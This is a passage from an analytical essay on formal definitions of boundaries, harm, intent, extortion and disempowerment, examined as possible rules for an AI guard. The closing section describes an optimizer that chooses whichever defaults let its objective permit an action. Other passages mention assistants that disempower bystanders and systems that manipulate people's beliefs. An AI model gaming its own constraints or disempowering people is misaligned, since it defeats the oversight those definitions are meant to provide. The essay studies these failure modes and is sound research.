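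If both quantities are zero, A and P form a Markov blanket, a set of variables that mediates between the inside and the outside as a latent does between two observations. Critch calls his version an "approximate directed Markov blanket" because it may leak and has separate channels in and out.

He also requires the system to make decisions. A decision rule takes the present V, A and P and returns probabilities for the next V and A. It ignores the environment, so it can be accurate only if the environment acts through the system's perceptions. Critch counts something as a living system if its decisions help to keep its boundary intact and its decision rule accurate. To measure a rule's description error, he suggests the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average number of extra bits of surprise for someone who predicts with the rule instead of the true probabilities. With that measure,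 the error divides exactly into two terms:

description error = infiltration + misfit.

The misfit is the gap between the rule and the best possible prediction from V, A and P alone. Critch notes that a rule can be perfect only if there is no infiltration.

The two terms depend on different things. Suppose a woman walks home every evening, and the only uncertainty is whether a man will hit and injure her. One decision rule comes from her life before the attacks began and always gives injury a 1 per cent chance. A second comes from her life since then.

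| What happens | Infiltration, in bits per evening | Error of the old rule | Error of the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| He hits her on half the evenings, without warning | 1 | 3.33 | 1 |
| He hits her on half the evenings, and she sees it coming but cannot escape | 0 | 3.33 | 0 |
| He hits her every evening | 0 | 6.64 | 0 |

Infiltration registers only the attacks that nobody could have predicted from her side of the boundary, so it falls to zero when the violence becomes regular. In the same way, a predictable husband's blows stopped counting under the statistical baseline. The old rule registers all three patterns, but only because somebody chose her earlier life as the standard.

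### Crossings that respect the other party

Living systems often open their boundaries to each other. Critch imagines two paramecia, Alex and Bailey, that exchange DNA. Alex's decision rule includes opening up to Bailey. If Alex does this without disrupting Bailey's own decision rule, and that rule leads Bailey to open up too, the DNA crosses Bailey's boundary without violating it. A violation is a crossing that does not follow the decision rule of the system whose boundary is crossed.

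Critch expects that fairly arbitrary colonies of living systems will tend to develop standard protocols for this kind of respect for boundaries. Parties can agree on a norm more easily if each can check whether the others are keeping it, and Critch thinks they can check mutual information and causation more easily than one another's idiosyncratic preferences. Respect for boundaries might then be a Schelling point, a solution that people converge on because it stands out. He compares it to the Belmont Report, an American statement of research ethics that protects the autonomy of human subjects.

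He calls the hypothesis speculation and adds, "I think there's a theorem here", but gives no proof. The hypothesis concerns interactions from which both sides gain. But paramecia also eat bacteria, and an attacker that gains nothing by cooperating has no obvious reason to adopt the norm.

One reader doubted that boundaries come first and cooperation second, because a baby starts inside its mother and acquires a boundary over years, and two people locked in a closet cannot keep any personal space. The reader would instead ask which boundaries work well for a given situation and goal. On that view, we need to know the goal before we can say where the boundary lies.

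### Dalrymple's definition and seven cases

Dalrymple turned the idea into a test for individual actions when a reader of *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* asked what "piercing" a membrane means. His boundaries divide a causal model of the world, not physical space. An action pierces a person's boundary if it makes the model that treats her as bounded predict less accurately than it would have without the action. He measures that model's error relative to the best model that uses the same variables but lets influences cross the boundary freely.

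Write B(a) for the error of the bounded model if someone does a, F(a) for the error of the freer model, and 0 for what would have happened otherwise. Then a pierces the boundary if

B(a) − F(a) > B(0) − F(0).

Subtracting F removes events that both models predict equally poorly, such as the result of a coin toss. Dalrymple gave a verdict on each of the seven cases the reader had supplied.

| What someone does to you | Does it pierce your boundary? | Dalrymple's reason |
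|---|---|---|
| Distracts you by talking | Probably not | Ordinary speech arrives through the senses |
| Destroys all your food sources | Almost surely not | Other rules have to cover this |
| Withholds a cure | Definitely not | Failing to help has no counterfactual impact |
| Encases your house in concrete with you inside | Probably | People can normally walk to nearby streets |
| Gives you food you would have bought | Probably not | You can still refuse it |
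| Offers a bad trade, knowing an advertisement has swayed you | Definitely not | The offer exploits your tendencies without corrupting them |
| Shows you the advertisement | Maybe | It depends on whether the persuasion is of an ordinary kind |

Depriving someone of food does not pierce their boundary, so burning their crops is not an attack under this definition. Neither is a rival firm's price cutting, which does less to them. Dalrymple accepts this and would also give the system a few positive goals, such as providing clean water, food and a breathable atmosphere. With these goals, the system would feed the victims of a siege. But the besieger would still not count as an attacker, so an exception allowing defence against piercing would not apply.

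He calls advertising a weak point of the concept and wants further criteria for psychological harm. He mentions the possibility of forbidding autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with people at all, but another reader thought this was probably not an option. The journalist's report causes no difficulty, because people read it in the ordinary way.

A robber's demand is harder to classify as an attack. His words reach the victim through her ears, and she hands over her wallet for the reasons anyone would. By the standard Dalrymple applies to speech and bad trades, the demand seems to pierce no boundary. Only shooting her if she refused would do that. A guard could still act on a prediction that the robber will shoot, but the definition would give it no basis for judging that taking the wallet was wrong.

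The example with concrete depends on a baseline. Dalrymple says that if somebody is already effectively imprisoned, more concrete adds no prediction error, so a second jailer doesn't pierce the boundary. The definition may also count the passer-by in the burning building as an attacker, because he blocks the trapped person's way to the street as effectively as a wall would, and she could walk out if he weren't there. Yet none of the theories of self-defence would make him liable to be killed.

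### A virus and a nutrient

Chipmonk's puzzle about cells tests these definitions on a virus that the cell itself lets in. A knife is an easier case because it touches the interior directly once it is through the skin. The virus first affects the cell's surface, which then affects the interior, much as happens with a nutrient. If we already know the state of the surface, observing the surroundings adds little information about the interior, so infiltration can be close to zero for both the virus and the nutrient.

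Critch's requirement that a living system maintain its own decision rule works better. A nutrient helps the cell carry on as before. A lethal virus makes the cell produce viruses until the cell dies, after which no decision rule describes it as a cell. The requirement answers Chipmonk without referring to what the cell wants.

The answer depends on which rule we call the cell's own. A decision rule covers every state of the interior, including infection. If the rule includes the clause "when viral genes are present, copy them", it predicts the infected cell's behavior very well. To count the infection as a breakdown, someone has to exclude that clause. Dalrymple's definition needs a similar decision, since he judges whether an influence falls within the boundary's "operating conditions".

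Biologists could count a crossed boundary as an attack on a cell if it reduces the cell's chances of surviving or reproducing. They can describe survival and reproduction without approving of either. This standard fails for people. It would count a contraceptive as an attack even though the user chose it, and it might not count imprisonment, since a prisoner may live a long and healthy life.

Chipmonk (2024), in *Boundary violations vs boundary dissolution*, later separated actions that breach a boundary from actions that destroy it. Injecting someone with harmless saline violates a boundary, while injecting a deadly poison dissolves it. Stealing from a house and burning it down differ in the same way. Chipmonk thinks it is more important to prevent dissolution. On this view, a virus that kills the cell is the more serious kind of event, however it got in. But the severity of the effect does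 not distinguish a nurse who injects saline from a stranger who does the same.

### Surgery with consent

Dalrymple uses surgery to explain why boundaries alone are not enough. In Chipmonk and Dalrymple's dialogue *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), he describes a patient who agrees to let a surgeon cut out a tumour. An overzealous protector of boundaries would stop the surgeon from cutting her. To allow the operation, the protector needs what Dalrymple calls boundary protocols, which he attributes to Critch's larger vision. He considers them strictly superior to his own version but does not see how to work out the mathematics.

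The case of the paramecia suggests a start. The patient's decision rule led her to sign the form and lie down, so the surgeon is acting in line with it. But during the operation she is under anaesthetic and decides nothing. What happens inside her depends on the surgeon, so infiltration is high just when the guard has to judge it. The guard must therefore work out what her earlier decision covered. If the surgeon also takes a healthy kidney, the signature and the anaesthetic are the same, and the guard can tell that he has wronged her only from what she consented to.

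A decision rule, as Critch defines it, does not require preferences. It may maximize a utility function, settle for whatever is good enough, or do neither, as long as it maps the system's present state to probabilities for its next one. The description error measures how well the rule predicts the system's behavior, not whether the system chooses well. A bacterium can therefore have a decision rule even if it has nothing we would call preferences.

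To respect a person's rule in a new situation, though, a guard has to know what she would decide, and in the case of surgery that is very close to knowing what she wants. A machine could still learn these facts about her without a theory of what she is owed. Values can enter in a second way when her consent is defective. Suppose the surgeon invented the tumour. The patient's decision rule worked normally on false information, and she opened her boundary just as an honestly informed patient would. To call this a violation, the guard needs a standard for when agreement counts. A designer could forbid all deception, but surgeons also leave out alarming details, and somebody would have to decide which omissions matter.

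### Drawing a blanket around something that moves

All of this assumes the machine knows which variables belong to the person. *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (Demski, 2023) presents an objection by Sam Eisenstat. A modeller usually starts with a graph of causes and effects whose nodes stand for parts of the world, and a Markov blanket is a set of nodes that insulates one part of the graph from another. Suppose the nodes are small regions of space at particular times, and a dog will run left if it hears a whistle and right if it doesn't. A blanket around both paths includes the empty lawn where the dog didn't run, and a blanket around neither fails to include the dog.

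We cannot draw the blanket after seeing which way the dog runs, because whether a set of nodes is a blanket depends on the probabilities before we learn the variables' values. Once we know every value, all the variables are trivially independent, so any set of nodes qualifies as a blanket. The modeller could instead use a single node to represent the dog wherever it goes, but Demski points out that this requires already knowing what the dog is, which is what we were supposed to use the blanket to find out.

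Wentworth replied that a blanket need not be a set of nodes. Any variable can serve as a blanket if the inside and the outside are independent given its value. "The temperature of the dog's skin" is such a variable, and it still refers to the dog's skin as the dog moves across the lawn. Demski accepted that his argument had made an unnecessary assumption and added a note to the title. Wentworth granted that the simplest set-up leaves out some information about where the agent is.

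This reply creates a problem for Critch, who needs causes to tell perception from action. A variable like skin temperature is a complicated function of the whole physical state, so it may have no place in the original causal graph. One reader suggested building a second, simpler causal model on top of the physical one, with every intervention in the simple model corresponding to interventions in the physical one. That might recover the missing causal directions, but someone would have to find a simple model that includes the dog.

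Scott Garrabrant, who works on a related formalism, supported most of Critch's approach but doubted some details. He thought a clean division of a boundary into active and passive features is unrealistic because both sides, or neither, may control some parts. Critch suggested measuring how much each side controls with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. Garrabrant also objected to the model's use of a single clock for the whole world. Dalrymple agrees that this is inadequate and prefers to record only which events can influence which.

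Philosophers have found a related gap in neuroscience, where Karl Friston and his colleagues use Markov blankets to describe living things. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues distinguish a "Pearl blanket", which is a feature of someone's model, from a "Friston blanket", which is supposed to be a border in the world. They argue that the mathematics supports only Pearl blankets, and that the case for a Friston blanket rests mostly on added premises. Dalrymple's boundaries are openly features of a model, and he mainly intends people to help choose what that model contains. This avoids the philosophers' objection, but it means that the people who build the model help decide who has a boundary at all.

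Finding a Markov blanket is not enough to identify an agent either. *Understanding Agency through Markov Blankets* notes that a rock has reasonably clear boundaries too. Critch also requires a self-perpetuating decision rule, but a rock reliably follows a very simple one, which is to stay the same.

### Evadable or unworkable

A reader of Chipmonk's 2024 essay thought no repair would succeed. The reader suspected that, for any precise membrane, it would be easy to list ways to torture or destroy the person without piercing it, or to show that people living near each other cannot all have such membranes. A membrane that covers a person's entire state has the second problem. People would cross each other's membranes constantly, so we would have to ask which crossings they had implicitly agreed to, and the definition of an attack would then depend on consent.

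Another commenter replied that this was an assertion about all membranes without a step-by-step argument. The objection is fair, and a membrane might still be one necessary part of a larger definition, as the commenter expected. But the thread also contains a more precise conjecture with a similar conclusion, though nobody there proved it. The conjecture is that someone who specifies the state of the membrane without referring to what is inside will probably specify too little, so that an adversary can still damage the inside, or too much, so that the protection itself frustrates the being it protects. Damage here is relative to the being's own implied preferences.

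Dalrymple's conclusion about food fits the first half of the dilemma, and the positive goals that fill the gap come from outside the definition. The list of these goals is short and few people would dispute it, but it still states what people need.

### Formal work since 2024

Interest in the programme has declined. Chipmonk's index *Boundaries / Membranes* (2023) lists about fifty posts, only four of which appeared after May 2024. Topos Institute's *Ontological Commitments for Boundaries* (2024), which came out of a workshop that April, proposes double categorical systems theory, a mathematical account of how systems fit together, as a language for describing boundaries. Possati's *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization* (2025) replaces the sharp border with a number between 0 and 1 at every point in space, which measures how independent the inside and outside are at that point.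 If separation is a matter of degree, a guard also needs a threshold for what counts as a violation.

The most concrete attempt is Zarncke's *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* (2025), which looks for agents in unlabelled data. The program discards inactive variables, groups the rest by mutual information and tests whether each group has a blanket, allowing a small leak. If the tests fail, it repeats the process with fewer groups. Zarncke ran it on simulations of simple machines in a shared environment. When the machines shared resources or otherwise interacted, the program soon merged them into one agent. It also treats separate solar panels as one agent if they respond to the sun in the same way. Zarncke does not yet have a method that works on real-world data, and notes that nobody can observe the inside of a human being in the detail such a method would need.

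This merging is a problem for a guard because two people in a fight interact intensely, and a program that joined them into one agent would find no boundary between attacker and victim. Zarncke expects real agents' boundaries to leak where the agents can act effectively on what they perceive, so a better method may identify attacker and victim as separate agents.

Even then it would record crossings in both directions, since a victim who breaks her attacker's arm crosses his boundary too. If the guard blamed whoever crossed first, it would again side with the burglar against the householder who grabs him, unless her boundary included the house. One reader of Chipmonk's dialogue with Dalrymple thought that boundaries could formalize property rights, but that culture and local law would determine where those boundaries are. The reader also doubted that bodily boundaries avoid such choices,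 asking when a fetus gets its own boundary and how much alcohol one person may give another before it counts as a violation.

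## Defining harm, intent and extortion with causal models and game theory

A guard that cannot identify an attacker from crossed boundaries could instead look at how much worse off someone leaves the victim, what he is trying to bring about, or whether he is using the victim's fear to get something. Computer scientists and game theorists have written formal definitions of all three. Many use a causal model, which is a set of variables and equations that compute each variable's value from its causes. For example, to find out what would have happened without a treatment, we set the treatment variable to "none" and solve the other equations again.

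### Harm

In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the other 40 per cent, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Under both, 80 per cent of patients recover, so a system that compares only outcomes cannot choose between them. Doctors prefer treatment 1 because it kills no one.

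Their formula for harm captures this preference:

harm = Σ over y* of P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) × max(0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)).

Here a is the action someone took, x the circumstances and y the outcome. ā is the default action we compare a with, and y* is an outcome that might have followed from the default. U measures how good each result is for the affected person. The formula counts only the cases in which that person would have been better off under the default.

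Suppose survival is worth 1, death is worth 0, and the default is no treatment. Treatment 1 does no harm. Treatment 2 kills a fifth of patients, half of whom would have lived untreated, so its expected harm is 0.1. The expected benefit is 0.3 for treatment 1 and 0.4 for treatment 2, so benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both. Richens and colleagues prove that this difference always equals the gain in expected utility over the default, so a system that maximizes expected utility ranks the two treatments equally. If the designer subtracts an extra penalty for harm, the system chooses treatment 1.

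The formula does not determine the default. If Alice decides not to give Bob a set of golf clubs, he is worse off than if she had given them to him, but nobody would say that she harmed him. If she is a shop clerk and Bob has already paid for the clubs, however, she has harmed him. Richens and colleagues get the right answer by changing the default from keeping the clubs to handing them over, reasoning that the clerk has an ethical obligation to do so. They offer no general method for choosing defaults, and compare this to choosing the control for a medical trial.

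Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of well-being, d, instead of a default action. On their definition, an action harms someone if:

1. the outcome is worth less to her than d; and
2. the action, as opposed to some alternative, caused this outcome instead of a better one.

The harm is "strict" if, in addition, the alternative would not have turned out even worse. The example of a customer who leaves no tip illustrates the role of d. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips, d includes the tip, so the customer harms the waiter. In much of Europe, d does not include the tip, so the customer does not harm the waiter, even though the causal structure and the utilities are the same in both places.

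Beckers and colleagues prefer a default level because a default action can hide real injuries. Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines and gives a drug that causes a rare and terrible allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default, the formula gives a result of no harm. Richens and colleagues would choose "no treatment" as the default, because the question is what the drug did, regardless of what the doctor was expected to do. Both approaches can give the right verdict, but only after someone has understood the purpose of the question.

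### A rival enters the market

Suppose a company's yearly profit falls from 100 to 60 when a rival opens nearby. If the default is that the rival stays out, the harm is max(0, 100 − 60) = 40. If the default is ordinary competition, the company would have earned 60 anyway, so the harm is 0. Beckers and colleagues' definition gives the same verdicts if d is set to the value of earning 100 in the first case and 60 in the second. Suppose instead that the rival sells below cost to drive the company out, and the company's profit falls to 20.

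| What the rival does | Company's profit | Harm if the default is no entry | Harm if the default is ordinary competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competes normally | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Sells below cost | 20 | 80 | 40 |

In the last column, the predatory competitor does harm and the ordinary one does not, which is the distinction a guard needs. But this is only because someone has already decided how much competition a company has to put up with. Whether the bailiff harms the debtor depends on the default in the same way.

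The definitions also require a utility function, and the choice is not always obvious. Beckers and colleagues usually take it from the affected person, but they might use a parent's view of what is good for a child to judge whether the parent harms the child by refusing ice cream.

### Paths, options and moving defaults

Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost them anyway, so simply comparing what happened with what would have happened without Alice's theft shows no harm. Richens and colleagues therefore let the user exclude some causal paths from the comparison, in this case the one by which Alice's theft prevents Eve's.

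Richens and colleagues then describe two cases with identical causal models. In the first, Alice steals one dollar from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing two. In the second, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who cannot stop Eve, shoots him so that he dies painlessly. Most people think Alice harms Bob in the first case, and the researchers report an argument that she does not in the second. They get both verdicts by excluding the path through Eve's action in the first case and including it in the second, but a machine could not derive that choice from the equations.

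Whether harm counts as strict also depends on which actions the model includes. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that swerves into a fence to avoid a stationary vehicle, injuring its passenger, Bob. If the car could only swerve or carry on, it harmed him but not strictly, since a collision would have been worse. Bob says the car could also have alerted him, and that he would have steered clear of both the fence and the vehicle. If the model includes that option, the harm is strict. The definition doesn't settle the dispute, and Beckers and colleagues don't intend it to. The two sides can use it to identify exactly what they disagree about, which is useful in court but less useful to a guard that has to act at once.

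Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, raise a problem with taking current practice as the default. In their hypothetical example, at least half of patients with latent tuberculosis would do better on strong antibiotics than untreated, and at least half would do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet between two thirds and five sixths would do worse on weak antibiotics than untreated. A clinic that switches whenever a new treatment helps at least as many patients as it harms could therefore move from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, leaving most of its patients worse off than if they had never been treated.

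The cycle arises because each treatment the clinic adopts becomes the default for judging the next. Keeping the original default would prevent it. Sawant and Stensrud instead recommend ranking treatments by expected utility, which cannot produce a cycle. That ranking doesn't depend on the default, but it cannot distinguish the treatment that never kills from the one that kills a fifth of patients.

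More recent definitions also require this choice. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) applies both kinds of definition to an AI's internal model of the world, but takes a baseline decision and a utility as given. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two actions and defines harm as the cases where the one that is better on average leaves a particular person worse off. Someone has to choose which two actions to compare. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses a contract to fix the default in advance, so that an operator cannot later pick whichever one makes the damage look smallest, but the parties still have to agree on that default.

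Even a fully specified definition of harm does not identify an aggressor. A victim who shoots her attacker harms him, and a driver whose brakes fail harms the pedestrian he hits. A designer might therefore add a condition about what the person intends.

### Intent

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define intent by asking what would remove the agent's reason to act. Take a set of outcome variables O and fix them at the values they would have if the agent did a. The agent intends to affect O by doing a if some other action then becomes at least as good for him:

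EU(a) ≤ max over a′ in REF(a) of EU(a′, with O fixed as a would leave it),

and no smaller set of variables has this effect. An outcome also counts as intended if it belongs to a larger set that passes this test. EU is expected utility according to the agent's own beliefs and preferences, and REF(a) is a reference set of other actions he might have taken.

In their example, Louis plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus will have lunch with Sibella. Rufus stands in the way of an inheritance Louis wants. Louis would not plant the bomb if Rufus were certain to die anyway, so he intends to kill Rufus. He doesn't intend to kill Sibella, because he would still plant it if she were certain to die anyway.

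Whoever applies the definition chooses the reference set, and that choice can involve a moral judgement. Suppose a man can save two people, which will ruin his new shoes, or save a third person and keep the shoes clean. He values each life at 10 and the shoes at 10.5, and subtracts 1 for the effort of either rescue. Saving two is then worth 20 − 10.5 − 1 = 8.5 to him and saving one is worth 9, so he saves one. If we compare this only with doing nothing, then under the definition he intends to save a life. To conclude that he also intends to spare his shoes, we have to include saving two in the reference set. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest including "what society views as the 'moral' choice(s)".

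Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) build on this definition in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. They object that part of the earlier account allows agents to intend things they cannot influence. For example, a video app that profits when viewers fall asleep with it running would intend them to fall asleep, even if it could not cause this. Under their definition, an agent intends to cause an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under another action would make the other action just as good. The agent can therefore intend only what it believes its decision affects.

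They also give a version that does not require knowing the agent's goals. An observer guarantees the outcome and watches whether the agent changes its behaviour. When a user told OpenAI's GPT-4 of a suspected heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, it urged them to call for help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it advised taking the aspirin. By this test, GPT-4 intended to get an ambulance called.

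The test can give the wrong answer. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make explosives. More probably, the added sentence alerted the model to what the text was. A guard trying to judge a suspect's intent would have a similar problem, because guaranteeing what the suspect wants may also change what he knows.

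Both definitions depend on how the modeller divides the world into variables. If one variable records where customers shop, the rival firm intends to change it, because the firm would not need to cut its prices if it already had the customers. If the model has separate variables for the rival's sales and the company's losses, the rival intends only the sales. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find the same effect in a version of the trolley problem where a man's body stops the trolley. Whether the person who diverts the trolley intends the man's death depends on whether the model has separate variables for the collision and the death.

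### Malice, indifference and accident

Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Help or Hinder*, try to infer hostility from movement alone. In their model, agent j receives a reward that depends on how well agent i is doing:

reward of j = ρ × (expected reward of i) − (cost of j's action).

If ρ is positive, j is a helper. If it is negative, j is a hinderer, who does better as i does worse. Suppose blocking i's path costs j 1 and lowers i's expected reward from 5 to 0. With ρ = −1, j gains 5 − 1 = 4 by blocking. With ρ = 0, j loses 1 and has no reason to do it. An observer who sees j block the path, with nothing else to gain from it, can infer that ρ is probably negative. The model makes the inference with Bayes' rule:

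P(goal | movements) ∝ P(movements | goal) × P(goal).

Ullman and colleagues showed 20 adults 96 short clips of a large and a small agent in a maze with a flower and a tree. After each clip, the participants said whether the large agent wanted to reach one of the objects, help the small agent or hinder it. The model's predictions correlated with the participants' judgments at 0.83 overall and at 0.81 for hindering. A model based on ten visual cues, such as the distance between the agents, reached a correlation of 0.77 overall.

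The definition of a hinderer fits the jealous attacker well, because he wants his victim to suffer, but it doesn't fit an indifferent attacker. Ward and colleagues describe a man who burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He places no weight on how Alice fares, so ρ = 0. He also doesn't intend to destroy the car, since he would light the fire even if the car were going to be wrecked anyway. Yet Alice, or a system guarding her property, has good reason to stop him. A burglar who would be just as happy to rob an empty house meets neither definition for the same reason.

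A guard that looked for malice or intent would miss an innocent threat, because his movements carry no information about his goals. A man who has been pushed off a cliff falls the same way whether he loves or hates the person below. P(movements | goal) is the same for every goal, so by Bayes' rule, watching him fall does not change an observer's estimate of his goal. The same is true of the driver once the brakes have failed. Thomson and Frowe would let the pedestrian defend herself against him, but the guard would not act.

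A designer could extend intent to cover side effects that the agent knows are almost certain, which lawyers call indirect intent. This would include the man who burns his garage, though not the falling man. It would also include the rival firm, which knows that its prices will bankrupt the company. To exclude the rival, the designer has to deny that bankruptcy through competition is harm, which again depends on the choice of default.

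Hindering also doesn't imply wrongdoing. A householder who holds her door shut against a burglar is hindering him. With a larger model, we could explain her behaviour as protecting her family, but we could equally explain the behaviour of the burglar's lookout as helping a friend. We could tell who is on whose side, but not which side is the aggressor.

### Extortion and trade

Extortion seems easier to define, because the threatener proposes to do something that would otherwise be pointless. In an example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice and Bob each have $10,000. Alice has a button that costs her $500 to press and destroys all of Bob's money, and she says she will press it unless he pays her $1,000.

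| What happens | Alice has | Bob has |
|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Bob pays | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| Bob refuses and Alice presses the button | $9,500 | $0 |
| Bob refuses and Alice does nothing | $10,000 | $10,000 |

Once Bob has refused, Alice only loses by pressing the button. The threat works if she can commit to pressing it and Bob believes her. In game-theoretic terms, she commits to an act that harms her and benefits her only through its target's response. An audience can make the commitment credible. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, points out that an extorter with twenty targets may want one to resist, because punishing that one pressures the other nineteen to comply.

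This description uses no moral terms, and it handles the case of the rival firm well. An ordinary price cut pays because customers respond to it, whatever the company does. Selling below cost may pay only if the company leaves the market. But the description also fits a strike, which costs the workers their wages and benefits them only if the employer gives in. It fits a creditor who spends more on a lawsuit than the debt is worth so that other debtors will pay, and a night watchman that deters attackers by threatening force. Like Nozick's conditions, it also misses attackers who make no demand, such as the silent assassin.

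Trade presents a further difficulty. According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade, since both sides prefer a payment to the worst outcome. In *extortion and trade negotiations*, Armstrong separates the two by means of a default point, which serves as the baseline. A case is extortion if:

1. the extorter likes the victim's surrender best;
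2. the victim likes surrender less than the default;
3. carrying out the threat leaves the extorter worse off than not carrying it out, and worse off than the default; and
4. carrying out the threat leaves the victim worse off than the default.

Alice's threat meets all four conditions. A buyer's threat to walk away from a sale does not meet them all, because if he leaves, the seller is back at the default.

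Armstrong then argues that people often disagree about what the default is. Suppose a photographer offers to sell an adulterous couple the pictures he has taken of them. If the default is that nobody sees the pictures, he is extorting money. If the couple happened to be in the background of a photograph he was about to publish, publication is the default and he is charging a fee to suppress it. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans assumed the default was a Cuba without nuclear missiles, while the Soviets assumed it was that countries could station missiles on their allies' territory, as the United States did in Turkey.

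Armstrong adds that having a known default matters more than having exactly the right one, because people can adjust to a default they know. This is sensible for contracts and treaties. A guard with a published default would at least be predictable, and people who disliked the default could plan around it, but the choice of default would still determine which side the guard defended.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* considers a default that requires no moral judgement, namely what the threatener would have done if he were simply maximizing his own utility. Alice would have left the button alone, so her demand is extortion. But suppose a robber would otherwise have shot his victim and taken the wallet from the body. Compared with that, "your money or your life" leaves both of them better off and counts as trade. This default favours people who were going to do harm anyway, as the statistical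 baseline favoured the slave-owner. Some useful laws would also technically count as extortion, such as a law that punishes people for failing to help in an emergency, if a complete egoist would have walked past.

People who use the same definitions can disagree about whether even a clear case of market pressure is extortion. In the comments on his later essay, Armstrong imagines a dominant buyer that wants a reputation for toughness, so it rejects a supplier's price of $10.50 even though finding and using another supplier will cost at least $11. He considers this closer to extortion because a small supplier that cannot sell to the only buyer will go out of business. He reaches that view by "abstracting away the property rights", which entitle the buyer to refuse. A reader thought it was not extortion, as long as the buyer could find another adequate supplier.

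### Losing control over one's options

Some definitions from 2025 and 2026 measure what a person is able to do instead of how well off she is. They build on empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions influence its future. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, study AI assistants that help one person and get in the way of another. They measure the bystander's empowerment as

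E = I(actions over the next H steps ; state after H steps),

the number of bits that her actions reveal about where things end up. If she is equally likely to walk to any of four rooms, her empowerment is 2 bits. If an assistant moves boxes so that every route leads to the same room, it is 0. The assistant disempowers her if her total empowerment over time is lower than it would have been under a reference assistant, such as one that moves at random.

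Yang and colleagues found disempowerment in 27 to 96 per cent of their randomly generated grid worlds, depending on the conditions. The assistant did not need malice or any knowledge of what the bystander wanted. The measure can therefore register indifferent attackers, which tests of malice miss. It also registers the passer-by in the fire exit, who cuts off the trapped person's options as effectively as someone blocking the door on purpose. However, it registers a guard that locks up a burglar as well, because the burglar is also disempowered.

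The formula also misses some real losses because it uses the actions people actually take. If a woman is certain to stay at home, her actions carry no information and her empowerment is 0 bits, so locking her in does not lower it. Infiltration missed predictable attacks for much the same reason. The original measure of empowerment avoids this by taking the maximum over all the ways she could act, but it is harder to compute.

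A system that protected everyone's power would also have to compare one person's power with another's. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes that AI systems try to increase an aggregate measure of human power. It lists possible side effects, including manipulating people's beliefs and redistributing power between them. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) repeats these warnings. If the system takes power from one person to give more to others, the formula for adding up power determines whether the change counts as a loss.

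Other definitions refer openly to people's values. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) defines a person's disempowerment as what she could have attained without an AI adviser minus what she can expect to get when relying on it. It values both by her initial preferences, and leaves for future work the cases in which the adviser changes those preferences. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) defines one form of disempowerment in terms of outcomes, and says that "alignment with one's values is at the heart" of its opposite. By that definition, someone can lose power while keeping every ability she had, for example if an assistant leads her to submit a public comment that doesn't reflect her values.

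### What each definition leaves open

A system could learn some of the inputs to these definitions from evidence, such as how a drug works, what a suspect believes or how much a customer values a loaf of bread. But two people who agree on all the facts can still choose different defaults, reference actions and excluded paths. In the table, "free choices" are those that the facts don't determine.

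| Definition | What evidence could supply | Free choices | A case that turns on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm (Richens and colleagues) | Causal equations; what the person prefers | Default action; which causal paths count; whose view of her good to use | Market entry: harm of 40 or 0 |
| Harm (Beckers and colleagues) | Causal equations; what the person prefers | Default well-being; list of options; whose view of her good to use | The missing tip |
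| Intent (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner) | The agent's beliefs and preferences | Reference actions; choice of variables | The man with new shoes |
| Intent (Ward and colleagues) | The agent's beliefs and preferences, or its behaviour under changed conditions | Alternative policies; choice of variables | Whether the rival intends the company's losses |
| Hindering (Ullman and colleagues) | Movements; costs of actions | List of possible goals and their prior probabilities | The householder at her door |
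| Extortion (Armstrong) | Both parties' preferences | Default point | The photographer |
| Disempowerment (Yang and colleagues) | How actions affect future states | Reference assistant; time horizon; which features of the world count as its state | The passer-by in the exit |
| Disempowerment (*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*) | The person's initial preferences; what she could attain alone | Using her initial preferences and life without the adviser as the standard | An adviser that changes what she wants |

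## How an optimizer could stretch the definitions

The choices in that table would do less damage if whoever made them had nothing to gain. In a courtroom, each side disputes the other's default, but a guard working alone can set its own, and one setting may permit an action that another forbids. If the guard is an optimizer, it searches for the actions or descriptions that score best on its objective, and it may search through the settings too.

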